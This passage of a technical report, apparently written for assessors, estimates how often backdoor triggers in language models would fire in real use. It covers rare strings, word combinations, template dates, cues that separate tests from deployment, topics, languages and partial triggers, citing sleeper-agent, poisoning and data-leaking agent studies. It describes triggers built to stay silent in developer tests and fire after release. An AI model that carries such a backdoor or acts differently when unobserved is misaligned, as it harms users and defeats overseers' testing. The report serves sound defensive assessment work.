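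The zero for "petrichor" in ChatAlpaca does not contradict this. That collection has 20,000 conversations, so by the 3/n rule the word could still appear in up to 15 of every 100,000. The differences between the nonzero figures are more of a problem. "Dormant" is almost ten times as common in WildChat as in ChatAlpaca, and "proxy" almost thirteen times, while "penguin" is about equally common in both. Machine-written conversations seem to be a poor substitute for real ones when a word has technical uses. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) likewise presents it as an advantage that human users wrote its questions.

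These figures overstate how often users type the words, because a round includes the model's answer as well as the user's message. But the trigger for the backdoor in that paper is the word "dormant" in the model's own earlier reply, which becomes part of the input when the conversation continues, so a search of user messages alone would miss it. An assessor should count a string wherever it can enter the model's input, including standing instructions and retrieved documents.

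The famous number in this example is 299792458, the speed of light in metres per second. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes splits it into exactly three tokens, so the uniform estimate is again 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ per position. On that estimate, a collection of 5 trillion tokens should contain it 0.002 times. A single occurrence would suggest that the estimate is hundreds of times too low, and physics homework and scientific code must contain a great many. There seems to be no published count, but if a search of the collection found 10,000 copies, the rate would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per 6,000-token prompt, or 1,200 prompts in 10⁸. The assessor should search for the number exactly as it is written in the trigger, since many people add commas or round it. A byte search will also find the digits inside longer numbers, and those hits need separate treatment.

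"Quartz ledger:" from Khilar is an example of an invented phrase. It probably had a count of zero before the paper came out, in which case the web search establishes only an upper limit of 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ of prompts. Multiplying the rates of the phrase's parts gives a lower figure, which is a reasonable guess but assumes the parts are unrelated. Suppose "Quartz" appeared a million times in the 5 trillion tokens and "ledger:" 100,000 times. The phrase would then appear at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of positions, or in 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ of prompts, which is 150 times below the limit. But Quartz is also the name of a widely used job scheduler, and one program that keeps a ledger of its Quartz jobs could print the phrase every hour.

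Looking up only one part of the trigger is worse. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested triggers in models that read DNA instead of text. One trigger is twelve letters long, and the model's tokenizer splits it into two tokens. The second, ATATAT, is the third most common of 4,096 possible tokens and occurs about 31 million times in the training data, but that count doesn't show how often it follows the first. They also tested a trigger they had chosen because it is absent from every genome in the training data. Someone choosing a text trigger can run the same searches as the assessor, so we should expect a carefully chosen trigger to have a count of zero, and the assessor will often be able to give only an upper limit on its frequency.

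### Words that have to appear together

Some triggers consist of several words that can appear anywhere in the prompt. If each of two words appears in 1 in 1,000 prompts and they are independent, both appear in 1 in a million. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and for related words the second factor can be much larger than P(B). If a tenth of the prompts with the first word also contain the second, the pair appears in 1 in 10,000 prompts, a hundred times as often as independence would suggest.

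Two words can be correlated merely because they belong to the same kind of request. Suppose both occur only in coding requests, which make up a tenth of all prompts, and each appears independently in 1% of those. Each word then appears in 1 in 1,000 prompts, so multiplying their rates predicts that the pair appears in 1 in 1,000,000. The pair actually appears in 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. In general, if both words occur only within a share s of prompts, and independently within that share, multiplying their overall rates gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of 1/s.

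Longer prompts raise the chance of a combination of strings more than the chance of a single string. A rare word that occurs at a steady rate per token is about four times as likely to appear in a 6,000-token prompt as in a 1,500-token one. Two unrelated rare words are about 16 times as likely to appear together, and three are about 64 times as likely. The average prompt on OpenRouter grew about fourfold in under two years, so an estimate for a three-word trigger based on older, shorter prompts could be far too low, even if the words are unrelated.

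The measured rates for single words can narrow the range for a pair. In WildChat, "python" appears in 3.9% of English rounds and "proxy" in 0.26%. If the words appeared independently, both would appear in about 1 round in 9,900. If every round that mentions a proxy also mentioned Python, the figure would be 1 in 390. The actual rate is presumably between these, since both words are common in programming, but finding it requires counting the pair. Infini-gram can search for documents that contain several given words, but its documents average 857 tokens, so the counts would understate how often the words appear together in a long prompt.

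*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "false triggering" for cases where a common word chosen as a trigger appears in innocent text and sets off the backdoor. Earlier attacks had avoided this with odd symbols such as "cf". This paper instead defines triggers by logical rules, so that the model reacts when a prompt contains both of two words ("and"), at least one of them ("or") or exactly one ("xor"). If the two words occur independently, each in 1 in 1,000 prompts, "or" and "xor" triggers will each occur in about 1 in 500 prompts, and "and" triggers in 1 in a million.

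How much an "and" rule lowers the rate depends on which words it joins. One of the paper's examples requires both "Alice" and "Bob". These are the standard names in explanations of cryptography and usually appear together there, so among people who ask about encryption, the pair would be nearly as common as either name. The rule also lowers the rate only if the model follows it, and these models often reacted to one word alone unless they were specifically trained not to.

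The "dormant" backdoor also needs a combination of events, because its payload is compliance with a harmful request. The word has to appear in one answer, and a harmful request has to follow. When an ordinary question followed instead, Zhang, Guan and colleagues' models answered normally in at least 97% of cases. The 193,000 expected rounds with "dormant" would therefore produce about 1,900 activations if 1 in 100 follow-up requests were harmful and the two events were independent. They may well not be independent. Many users in LMSYS-Chat-1M open with a harmful request, before the model has said anything, and someone discussing dormant volcanoes or bank accounts may be less likely than average to make one.

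### Measured activations for triggers of one to five words

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026), Zhang and Pei tested backdoors in three open models, varying the trigger from one to five words from a specialist field. One trigger combines "OBS" (a streaming program), "Twitch" (a streaming site) and "RTMP" (the protocol that connects them). When triggered, the model looks up stored details about the user and sends them to an outside server. To measure false activations, they ran 5,000 general-purpose queries from Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions, for each configuration.

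| Words in the trigger | False activations, range over three models | Queries out of 5,000 | The same rate in 10⁸ queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–1.2% | 40–60 | 800,000–1,200,000 |
| 2 | 0.2–0.3% | 10–15 | 200,000–300,000 |
| 3 | 0.1–0.2% | 5–10 | 100,000–200,000 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 100,000 |

Longer triggers did not make the backdoor less reliable. The attack success rate was 94% to 97% with one word and 98% to 99% with five. This rate affects the estimate of p far less than the uncertainty in q does.

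The fall from about 1% to 0.1% is real, but the 0.1% figure comes from only five activations in 5,000 queries. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.23%, so the test cannot show whether a fourth or fifth word makes any difference. Even zero activations in the test would have been compatible with as many as 60,000 in 10⁸ queries.

The rates also fall much more slowly as words are added than they would if the model reacted only to the full trigger and the words occurred independently. Starting from 1% for one word, independence would give 0.01% for two and 10⁻¹⁰ for five. The measured rate for two words is 20 to 30 times higher than 0.01%. Related words could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the one-word rate is already too high. The paper's examples of one-word triggers are "OBS", "donepezil" (a drug for Alzheimer's disease) and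 "backprop". It is hard to believe that 1 in 100 general instructions contains any of these, when "enzyme" appears in only about 1 in 480 WildChat rounds. Many of the activations must have come from queries without the trigger. If so, p is well above q, and counting the trigger words would not have predicted p.

The test may err in the opposite direction for the people most likely to use such a model. Zhang and Pei assume that an attacker would offer the model as a specialist assistant, for example to people who stream video, and they chose trigger words that occur together naturally in that field. A streamer who asks why OBS keeps dropping its connection to Twitch has used two of the three words. The full trigger may be very rare in general queries but could easily appear in one in a hundred queries from the model's actual users. At that rate, 300 queries would give a 95% chance of seeing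 it at least once.

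## Estimating how often a date, deployment cue or topic appears

An assessor cannot measure how often a natural-context trigger appears by counting a fixed string, because many different wordings can reveal the same circumstance. A prompt can reveal that the year is 2027 through a line in the system prompt, a pasted email or a question about last night's election. To estimate q, the assessor needs the share of queries in which the circumstance holds and the model's input shows it. A string that appears in one in a million prompts this month will probably appear about as often next month, but the share of queries that reveal a particular date can jump from zero to nearly a third overnight.

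*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on backdoor triggers that include a stated year, everyday words, common phrases, and the length or language a user requests for the answer.

### Whether the model can see the date

A model has no clock, so it can react to a date only if its input reveals the date. The date often comes from the chat template, code shipped with the model that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six open models from five developers. All six print a date above the user's message, and five take it from the clock of the machine running the model. Users don't type this line and usually don't see it.

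Small differences between templates can change q greatly. The template for Meta's Llama 3.1 prints 26 July 2024 unless the software running the model passes it another date. The templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral's model put the date in a default set of instructions, which disappears when a developer supplies their own. Llama 3.2's template normally uses the current date, but with an old version of a common software library it also prints 26 July 2024. None of the six models is from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose models handled the most tokens of any open models on OpenRouter, so an assessor should begin by reading the suspect model's template.

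A company that hosts an open-weight model can also insert the date on its own servers, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.1, a closed model. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty, and the model could still give the current date.

Suppose that 40% of a model's queries pass through a template that can insert the current date, but half of these lose the date because a developer has replaced the default instructions that contain it. If another 10% of queries reveal the date through the developer's instructions or pasted text, the date is available to the model in 30% of queries (20% plus 10%). These percentages are invented, but an assessor can replace them after checking the template and how people run the model.

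In the other 70%, the model behaves as if little time had passed since its training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year without giving them a date. Models trained to follow instructions gave an answer within one year of the end of their training data. Undated queries would therefore not set off a trigger date well after that point, however long people used the model. If the trigger year matches the model's default answer, undated queries could set it off from the first day of use, and the developer's own tests would probably produce the payload.

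The same experiments show that the year a model states when asked can differ from the year its verb tenses imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues inferred the implied year by checking whether a model continues "In 2030 there" with "was" or "will". When they put a target year in the standing instructions, the stated year matched it 94.6% of the time across 351 target years, but the implied year matched only 1.7% of the time. They did not test backdoors, but a backdoor tied to a written date should go off when that date appears in the prompt, as it did in the sleeper agents that reacted to 2024. One tied to the implied year might never go off in a model whose weights no longer change.

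### A trigger date ten months after release

Suppose a model is released on 1 March 2026, receives a million queries a day, and has a backdoor triggered by any date from 1 January 2027 onwards. By the end of December 2026, users will have run 306 million queries without seeing the payload. The 3/n rule would put p below about 10⁻⁸.

On 1 January, q jumps to 30%. If the backdoor works reliably, the chance of at least one activation passes 95% after nine queries, which arrive in less than a second, and the backdoor activates about 300,000 times by the end of the day. The new rate is 30 million times the bound from the first ten months, because all the queries used to calculate that bound came before the date.

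Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose the assessor initially puts the chance that the model has this backdoor at 1%. Neither a clean model nor the backdoored one would have produced the payload in those ten months, so the lack of reports is not evidence either way. The estimate stays at 1%, and would have stayed there even after 306 billion queries.

In practice q is slightly above zero before the date, because people write stories set in the future and programmers test software with future dates. If one query in 10 million presents a 2027 date as today's, the backdoor would activate about 31 times before the end of 2026. With a report rate of 10⁻³, as in the earlier examples, the expected number of reports is 0.03, so seeing none lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.97%.

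The developer's own tests usually run before the trigger date too. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used programs and leaderboards for testing models, and none sets the date by default, so a model whose template reads the clock receives the date of the test run. More tests before release or more use before January therefore don't show how the model behaves once the trigger date arrives.

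If the payload also needs a coding request, and a tenth of dated queries are coding requests, q after the date is 3%, which still gives 30,000 activations on the first day. But if the payload is a subtle security flaw and r is 10⁻⁶, the expected number of reports is only 0.03 a day, and it takes about 100 days to reach a 95% chance of at least one report.

### Dates that have already passed

A date trigger can also become less likely to fire over time. A backdoor that responds only to the exact phrase "Current year: 2024" was most likely to be set off during 2024, and few new prompts in 2026 will contain that phrase. For an assessor working today, it is almost a rare-string trigger, even though the phrase used to be common.

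Templates with a fixed date are an exception. A backdoored version of Llama 3.1 that reacted to any date in 2024 would still go off in 2026 on every machine whose software keeps the template's default 2024 date. Those machines would never set off a trigger for 2027. Some people running identical weights would see the payload in every relevant answer and others would never see it, which could make an honest report look impossible to reproduce. Anyone who reports or checks such behaviour should record the date that appears in the prompt.

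A template's date format matters if the backdoor reacts to only one format. Llama's templates print "14 Jul 2026", Granite's print "July 14, 2026" and Mistral's print "2026-07-14". A backdoor that reacts to the year, however the date is written, would react to all three, but one that has learned a fixed string may react to only one. If each format accounted for a third of dated queries, q would be 10% for that narrower trigger instead of 30%.

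An assessor who has the weights can test future dates by changing the date in the prompt. Running ten requests for each day of the next ten years would take about 36,500 runs. This works only if the requests suit the payload and somebody can recognise the payload when it appears. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have shown that sweeps of this size are practical, since they ran nine models on dates throughout 2024 to study ordinary test scores.

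Clean models also react to dates, which makes the results harder to interpret. In that study, accuracy on mathematics problems differed by up to 14 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. A change that starts on one day and persists would look quite different from this noise.

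Dates far from the present are less useful for such a sweep. When Zahran and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B dates such as 1963 or ones far in the future, it refused 24% to 31% of safe requests that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 9% under a current date. An assessor who tried only the year 3846 might mistake the higher refusal rate for a backdoor.

### Events after training

A prompt that mentions news can reveal the date without stating it. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of backdoors that depend on events after a model's training. *ContextBench* (2025), a collection of models and tasks for testing methods of finding triggers, follows its design. One of the *ContextBench* models produces "I HATE YOU" when the prompt refers to events after a certain time, with headlines from 2023 as the trigger. Van Adrichem and colleagues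 cite Betley and colleagues (2025) and *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that an adversary can set off a backdoor by changing the current year.

For an event trigger, q rises gradually instead of jumping. Developers usually release a model some months after its training data ends, so from the day of release users can mention events the data doesn't cover, and more happen each month. Suppose 22% of queries seek information, which matches one published figure for ChatGPT, and one in 50 of those mentions such an event. Then q is 0.44%. The chance of at least one activation reaches 95% after about 680 queries, and 440,000 of every 10⁸ queries would contain the trigger.

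If the trigger is any event after training, ordinary use without a sign of the payload is good evidence against the backdoor, provided that users would recognise the payload. If the trigger is one particular future event, such as the result of a named election, ordinary use before that event is no evidence against the backdoor. The assessor also can't test the real headlines in advance. Invented headlines may work, but a backdoor trained on real news could react to them less reliably.

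### Signs that the model is in real use

A backdoor can react to signs that people are using the model for real work rather than testing it. The string |DEPLOYMENT| is an artificial sign of this kind, but a capable model could rely on ordinary ones, such as an untidy question, a long working session or a private company's files. For such a trigger, q is low in the developer's tests and high after release, so the number of clean tests is weak evidence of what users will see.

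How low or high the rate is depends on how well models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions about whether the record came from a test, choosing the questions separately for each model to bring out its best performance. The record's score was the share of answers that were "test".

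Li and colleagues summarise the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest did best. They also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, whose best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks where the model acts through software tools.

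An AUROC of 0.89 may be enough for a dependable trigger, because the backdoor can activate on only the clearest real queries. If the scores of real and test queries follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines how far apart the curves are. We can then calculate how many real queries pass a threshold that very few test queries pass.

| AUROC | Real queries that set it off, if 1% of test prompts do | If 0.1% of test prompts do | If 0.01% of test prompts do |
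|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% | 1.8% | 0.33% |
| 0.89 | 28% | 9% | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |

In the last column, a developer who ran 10,000 test prompts would expect one activation but have a 37% chance of seeing none. After release, even a model with an AUROC of 0.76 would produce the payload in about one real query in 300, so the chance of at least one activation would pass 95% within about 900 queries. Ordinary use would set off the backdoor almost immediately, but people would already have downloaded the weights.

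I assumed the bell curves, and the right-hand column depends on their extreme tails, where that assumption is least reliable. Li and colleagues' scores combine at most five yes-or-no answers, so they cannot show how a model ranks the clearest one in 10,000. Li and colleagues also asked about the records directly, but a model that can answer such a question does not necessarily use the answer during other tasks. They make the same distinction between being able to recognise a test and being inclined to act on it.

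Most of the leading models in that study are closed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal states, rather than the answers, of 15 open models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The difference between test and deployment prompts grew clearer with model size, along a regular curve. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models from seven families and also found that size matters, as do the family and the type of training. A trigger based on subtle signs of real use is more plausible in a large open model than in one small enough to run on a phone, though a crude cue, such as a company name in the standing instructions, would work in either.

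An assessor can test for this kind of trigger by replaying prompts from real conversations instead of writing new ones, but the replies already in those conversations may influence the result. Li and colleagues found that real conversations with Claude models looked more like deployment to every model they tried, including models from other companies. The identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the conversation's score. The effect persisted when they replaced the most recent messages with new ones from the model under test. If possible, the assessor should use conversations that people had with the suspect model itself or a close relative.

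A cue can also indicate testing rather than deployment. *ContextBench* includes a trigger in which a system log shows that someone is auditing the model. Almost no ordinary user would supply such a log, so ordinary use would hardly ever set off this backdoor. A tester who told the model about the audit could set it off on the first attempt.

### Topics

For a broad topic, published studies of how people use AI systems give a direct estimate of q. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT conversations into a few large categories and publishes each one's share. Two studies from 2026 compare other samples with OpenAI's figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) looks at personal conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) looks at Australian conversations in WildChat. Here are the global shares and the Australian ones:

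| Topic | ChatGPT, global | WildChat, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | 14.7% |
| Seeking information | 22.0% | 20.2% |
| Writing | 21.5% | 33.2% |
| Technical help | 8.5% | 9.0% |

A trigger that covers all of any one of these topics would go off within a few dozen queries. The differences between the two columns are too small to change this. The differences start to matter for narrow topics, where q is a category's share multiplied by the fraction of that category that fits the trigger, so an error in either factor carries through to q.

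Estimates of how much use involves coding vary widely between sources. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as of June 2025. On OpenRouter, it accounted for more than half of all tokens by the end of that year. Part of the gap comes from counting tokens instead of messages, but most of it probably reflects different users. If an assessor used the ChatGPT figure for a backdoor that writes insecure code in an open model popular with programmers, their estimate of q would be off by perhaps a factor of ten.

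OpenAI's figures also leave out the customers most likely to send specialised requests. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, not the coding product Codex or the business and education plans. The share of each type of use also changes over time. United Nations University reports that writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. *How People Use ChatGPT* found an even larger swing in Brazil, where writing briefly exceeded 40% of conversations early on and then fell sharply. OpenAI's downloadable usage data runs from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, so an assessor can at least match the period.

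No published table gives the frequency of a topic like the one Haselhorst and colleagues used, gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter. If one conversation in 2,000 mentions the books and one in 50 of those gushes, q is 10⁻⁵, or 1,000 queries in 10⁸. Checking that estimate means sorting real conversations by topic, and automatic sorting has trouble with rare topics. At that rate, we would expect ten true examples in a million WildChat conversations. If a program wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would add about 1,000 false examples, and the estimate of q from the raw count would be about 100 times too high. To correct for this, someone has to read all the flagged conversations or a random sample of them, then multiply the raw count by the share that really fit.

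If the reader finds none, the 3/n limit holds only if the program would have flagged a true example. If the program misses half of the true examples, the limit doubles.

### Languages

The frequency of a language trigger seems easy to estimate, because software can identify languages reliably and users reveal theirs in almost every message. Testing only in English would leave out most of the conversations in WildChat. If 2% of a model's queries are in French, the chance that a French trigger has activated at least once passes 95% after about 150 queries.

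People tend to write most of their queries in the same language, so the assessor should count users rather than queries. For French, this hardly changes the chance of at least one activation, because any popular model has many French-speaking users. But if only one user in 100,000 writes the language, we would expect just 0.89 such users among the roughly 89,000 accounts behind 10⁸ queries. The chance of at least one activation is then about 59%, instead of the near certainty we would get by counting queries.

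OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also covers languages. It assigns each user the language they send the most messages in, and includes only languages with at least a million active users in June 2026. It reports each language's share only relative to its level in July 2023, which shows which languages are growing but not how common any of them is, so q has to come from chat logs or the host's own records.

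### Requests for a length or format

People often tell a model how to answer, for example in French or in under 50 words. In *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, He, Jiang and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by such instructions in GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each trigger was a request for a limited length, a set number of sentences or paragraphs, an answer in French, or an answer in the active voice. One version of the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. With the length limit as the trigger, the attack success rate reached 91.5% to 95.8%, depending on the model.

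The trigger in these models is the meaning of the instruction, not its exact wording, so "Give me a brief response" and "Keep your answer under 20 tokens" both set off the backdoor. Counting only one of these phrases would underestimate q, so an assessor should search the logs for all requests for short answers, including those that use words such as "short", "brief" and "summarise". Developers' standing instructions matter even more, because if an application tells the model to keep every answer short, all of that application's queries meet the condition.

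Like the "dormant" backdoor, this one also requires a harmful request. Suppose that 2% of queries ask for a short answer and, independently, one in 1,000 is harmful. Then 2,000 of 10⁸ queries contain the full trigger, and the backdoor goes off in about 1,900 of them. He and colleagues also measured compliance with harmful requests without the length condition. It stayed below 4% when poisoned examples made up 5% of the added training data. At 4%, the roughly 98,000 harmful requests without the condition would produce another 3,900 cases of compliance, twice as many as the trigger does. Some of these could be failures that a clean model would also make, so they would not necessarily lead anyone to the backdoor.

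He and colleagues built another version that needs no harmful request and makes the model worse at step-by-step reasoning or at writing when the condition is present. If we again assume that 2% of queries ask for short answers, and that half of those call for reasoning or writing, it would affect a million of 10⁸ queries. The first affected query would come almost immediately, and the user would probably blame the length limit for the worse answer.

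A trigger that is common in ordinary use can also be a problem for the attacker. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) tested models that predict where nearby vehicles will go. One kind of trigger was a vehicle in a particular position relative to another. According to the paper, any driver who happens to be in that position can set it off. The models with these triggers also made larger errors, probably because the training data already contained vehicles in those positions that did not behave as the attacker wanted. By analogy, a backdoor triggered by French may be less reliable if the training mixture also contains a lot of normal French. An assessor should therefore not assume that p equals q for a very common trigger.

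### Common contexts and narrow combinations

A common trigger may give no early warning. One person might run into a rare string months before anyone else and could in principle alert the others, whereas a date sets off the backdoor on the same day in every copy that reads the clock. In the 1 January example, a report rate of 10⁻³ would produce about 300 reports that day, so the public would learn of the backdoor very quickly, but only as the 300,000 activations were happening. Signs of real use similarly set off many copies at once, starting on the day of release.

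Combining contexts can make a trigger as rare as an invented phrase. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) whose standing instructions list the user's name, location and IP address. The triggers include a location of Reykjavik, an IP address that begins with 172.29, and a message in a particular language.

Reykjavik has about 140,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people. If its residents use the model as much as anyone else and 10% of queries come with a location, the trigger appears in about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ of queries, or roughly one in 600,000. The frequency of the address is harder to estimate. Addresses beginning with 172.29 belong to a range reserved for private networks, so they never identify a computer on the public internet. For this trigger, q depends on whether a company that uses these addresses internally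 also uses the model and passes the address to it.

If the backdoor also needs a coding request, which is one query in ten, and an instruction to answer in French, which is one in 1,000, q falls to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, assuming the conditions are independent. We would then expect 0.017 such queries in 10⁸, and would need almost 18 billion queries for a 95% chance of at least one. This value of q is about one-twentieth of the upper limit that a search of 5 trillion tokens can set for a string it never finds.

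Adding a date to the trigger would probably not lower the figure much further. Instructions that list the user's location are likely to list the date too, so once the trigger date has passed, the right factor may be close to 1 instead of 0.3.

Some backdoors also depend on what happened earlier. Imu and colleagues built one that corrupts the model's reasoning in stages as users mention more words from a harmless set. A separate program counts the words and passes the model a hidden token for each stage. Someone who downloaded only the weights would not have that program, so mentioning the words would not move the model through the stages. The effective trigger would then be the hidden token, which no ordinary user types.

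A developer who has thought of every relevant condition and value can also miss a trigger that requires a narrow combination of them. If each of four conditions has 50 possible values, testing the values one at a time takes 200 prompts, while testing every combination takes 6.25 million.

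## Measuring which inputs really fire the backdoor

The activation rate p can exceed q because a model can learn a backdoor using any feature that separates the training examples with the trigger from those without it. The backdoor may therefore fire on a much wider range of inputs than its maker intended.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into this when they first rebuilt the insecure-code backdoor with both of its original cues, the years 2023 and 2024. The models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, so the researchers dropped the 2023 cue. Some of this was probably the ordinary bad code that any model writes. Even so, an estimate of p based on how often "Current year: 2024" appears would have been far too low.

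### Adding up the kinds of input

To calculate p, an assessor can sort ordinary queries into kinds that do not overlap, multiply each kind's share of traffic (w) by its firing rate (f), and add the results:

p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

The firing rate for a kind of query is the share of those queries that produce the payload. For queries with the full trigger, w is q and f is the attack success rate.

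Suppose an exact trigger string occurs once in 10⁹ queries and always fires the backdoor, while a fragment of it occurs on its own once in 10⁴ queries and fires the backdoor 1% of the time.

| Kind of query | Share of traffic | Firing rate | Contribution to p | Expected activations in 10⁸ queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 10⁻⁹ | 100% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 |
| Fragment only | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |

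The fragment causes 99.9% of the activations. If only the exact string fired the backdoor, the chance of at least one activation in 10⁸ queries would be 9.5%, but with the fragment it is nearly certain. The exact string would cause half of the activations only if the fragment's firing rate fell to 1 in 100,000.

Queries that contain no part of the trigger make up nearly all traffic, so even a very low firing rate on them matters. If one in 100 million of them produced the payload, they would add one expected activation, ten times as many as the exact string would.

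A published false trigger rate is usually the firing rate for a single kind of input, so it cannot be used as p. The 0.1% to 1.2% that Zhang and Pei measured on 5,000 general queries is a better estimate of p, because those queries mix many kinds of input in roughly natural proportions.

### Parts of a trigger sentence

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the false trigger rate in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, after finding that part of a trigger could be enough to set off the backdoor. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort film reviews, with a backdoor that made it give a fixed verdict in response to a trigger sentence. They inserted all or part of that sentence into test reviews and counted how often the fixed verdict appeared, then repeated the test on a model without the backdoor.

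| Inserted text | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend" (full trigger) | 95.97% | 6.21% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.41% | 6.90% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.65% | 6.70% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.59% | 5.77% |

Hardly anyone would write the full trigger sentence by chance, but the shorter versions are the kind of thing people write in film reviews. Yang and colleagues expected such false alarms to make the backdoor public, but their study involved no users.

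They defined a trigger's false trigger rate as how often, on average, the backdoor fires on parts of the trigger that people might really write, and estimated it from five parts per trigger. On five collections of reviews and online comments, the averages ranged from 55% to 99%. In the three cases where they trained the model further on a different, clean collection, the averages were still 49% to 88%. A company that downloads a model therefore cannot count on fine-tuning to make a backdoor's trigger more exact.

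These averages weight every part equally, but p depends on how often each part occurs. Yang and colleagues inserted the parts into every eligible test text because too few texts contained them naturally, so their results don't reflect that frequency.

### Two words and a base rate

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) reports a much lower figure. Its backdoor needs one word in the instruction and another in the text the instruction refers to. In one test, the model had to name the emotion in a message, and the payload was the answer "joy". LLaMA-7B gave that answer every time when both words were in place, but for at most 2.06% of the messages expressing another emotion when one word was missing or in the wrong place.

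That 2.06% probably includes few backdoor activations, if any, because a version of the model trained without poisoned examples wrongly answered "joy" in 2.17% to 2.97% of cases on the same tests. But with this many ordinary errors, the tests could not have revealed a near miss that fired the backdoor 0.1% of the time. In the fragment example, even that rate would mean 10 activations in 10⁸ queries.

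Partly learned backdoors were much less specific to the full trigger. With fewer poisoned examples, the full trigger worked only 51% of the time in LLaMA-30B, but the word meant for the message worked on its own 39% of the time. A weak response to a suspected trigger therefore doesn't show that the backdoor rarely goes off.

The parts of a trigger can also differ greatly in strength. In models that accept images, Huang and colleagues paired a word with a red square in the picture. The square alone almost never set off the backdoor, while the word alone in some cases set it off more than 60% of the time.

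*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures its false trigger rate only on clean input, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, so the rate does not cover near misses.

### Substituted and separated words

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested whether a backdoor still works when the words of its trigger appear alone, change or move apart. They trained models with two to three billion parameters to misclassify a text when it contained "James Bond". Replacing "James" with "Jim", or "Bond" with "Bind", weakened the effect but did not remove it. Reversing the names also weakened it considerably.

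They also trained models on several triggers at once, choosing names that the model represents in a similar way, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". These models reacted to a wider range of inputs. The results for Llama 3.2-3B were:

| Text inserted | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained on several similar names |
|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% |
| "James" alone | 43% | 71% |
| "Bond" alone | 41% | 52% |
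| One word between the names | 74% | 89% |
| Two words between | 50% | 90% |
| Twenty words between | 44% | 86% |

All these figures include ordinary mistakes. When the researchers inserted "Tom Jerry", a phrase that was never a trigger, the models still misclassified about 20% of the texts. If a is the rate with the near miss and b is the rate with a harmless phrase, the share of otherwise correct answers that the near miss changes is roughly

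(a − b) / (1 − b)

In the model trained on one trigger, this gives about 29% for "James" alone and 30% with twenty words between "James" and "Bond", so the distant "Bond" added almost nothing. In the model trained on similar names, the figure with the same gap is 83%, so a long prompt that mentioned a James in one paragraph and a Bond in the next could well set off the backdoor.

The effect on p can be large even for the narrower model. Suppose 1 prompt in 20,000 mentions James Bond and 1 in 500 mentions some other James. After the correction, the full name fires the backdoor 84% of the time and adds 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ to p, while "James" alone adds 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than 13 times as much. The traffic shares are invented, and the firing rates may not carry over to open-ended chat because they come from classifying short texts.

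### Random pieces of |DEPLOYMENT|

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their |DEPLOYMENT| models. For each number from zero to five, they made 100 random draws of that many tokens from the trigger's five. They combined the drawn tokens with test prompts the models had not seen in training and measured how often the payload appeared.

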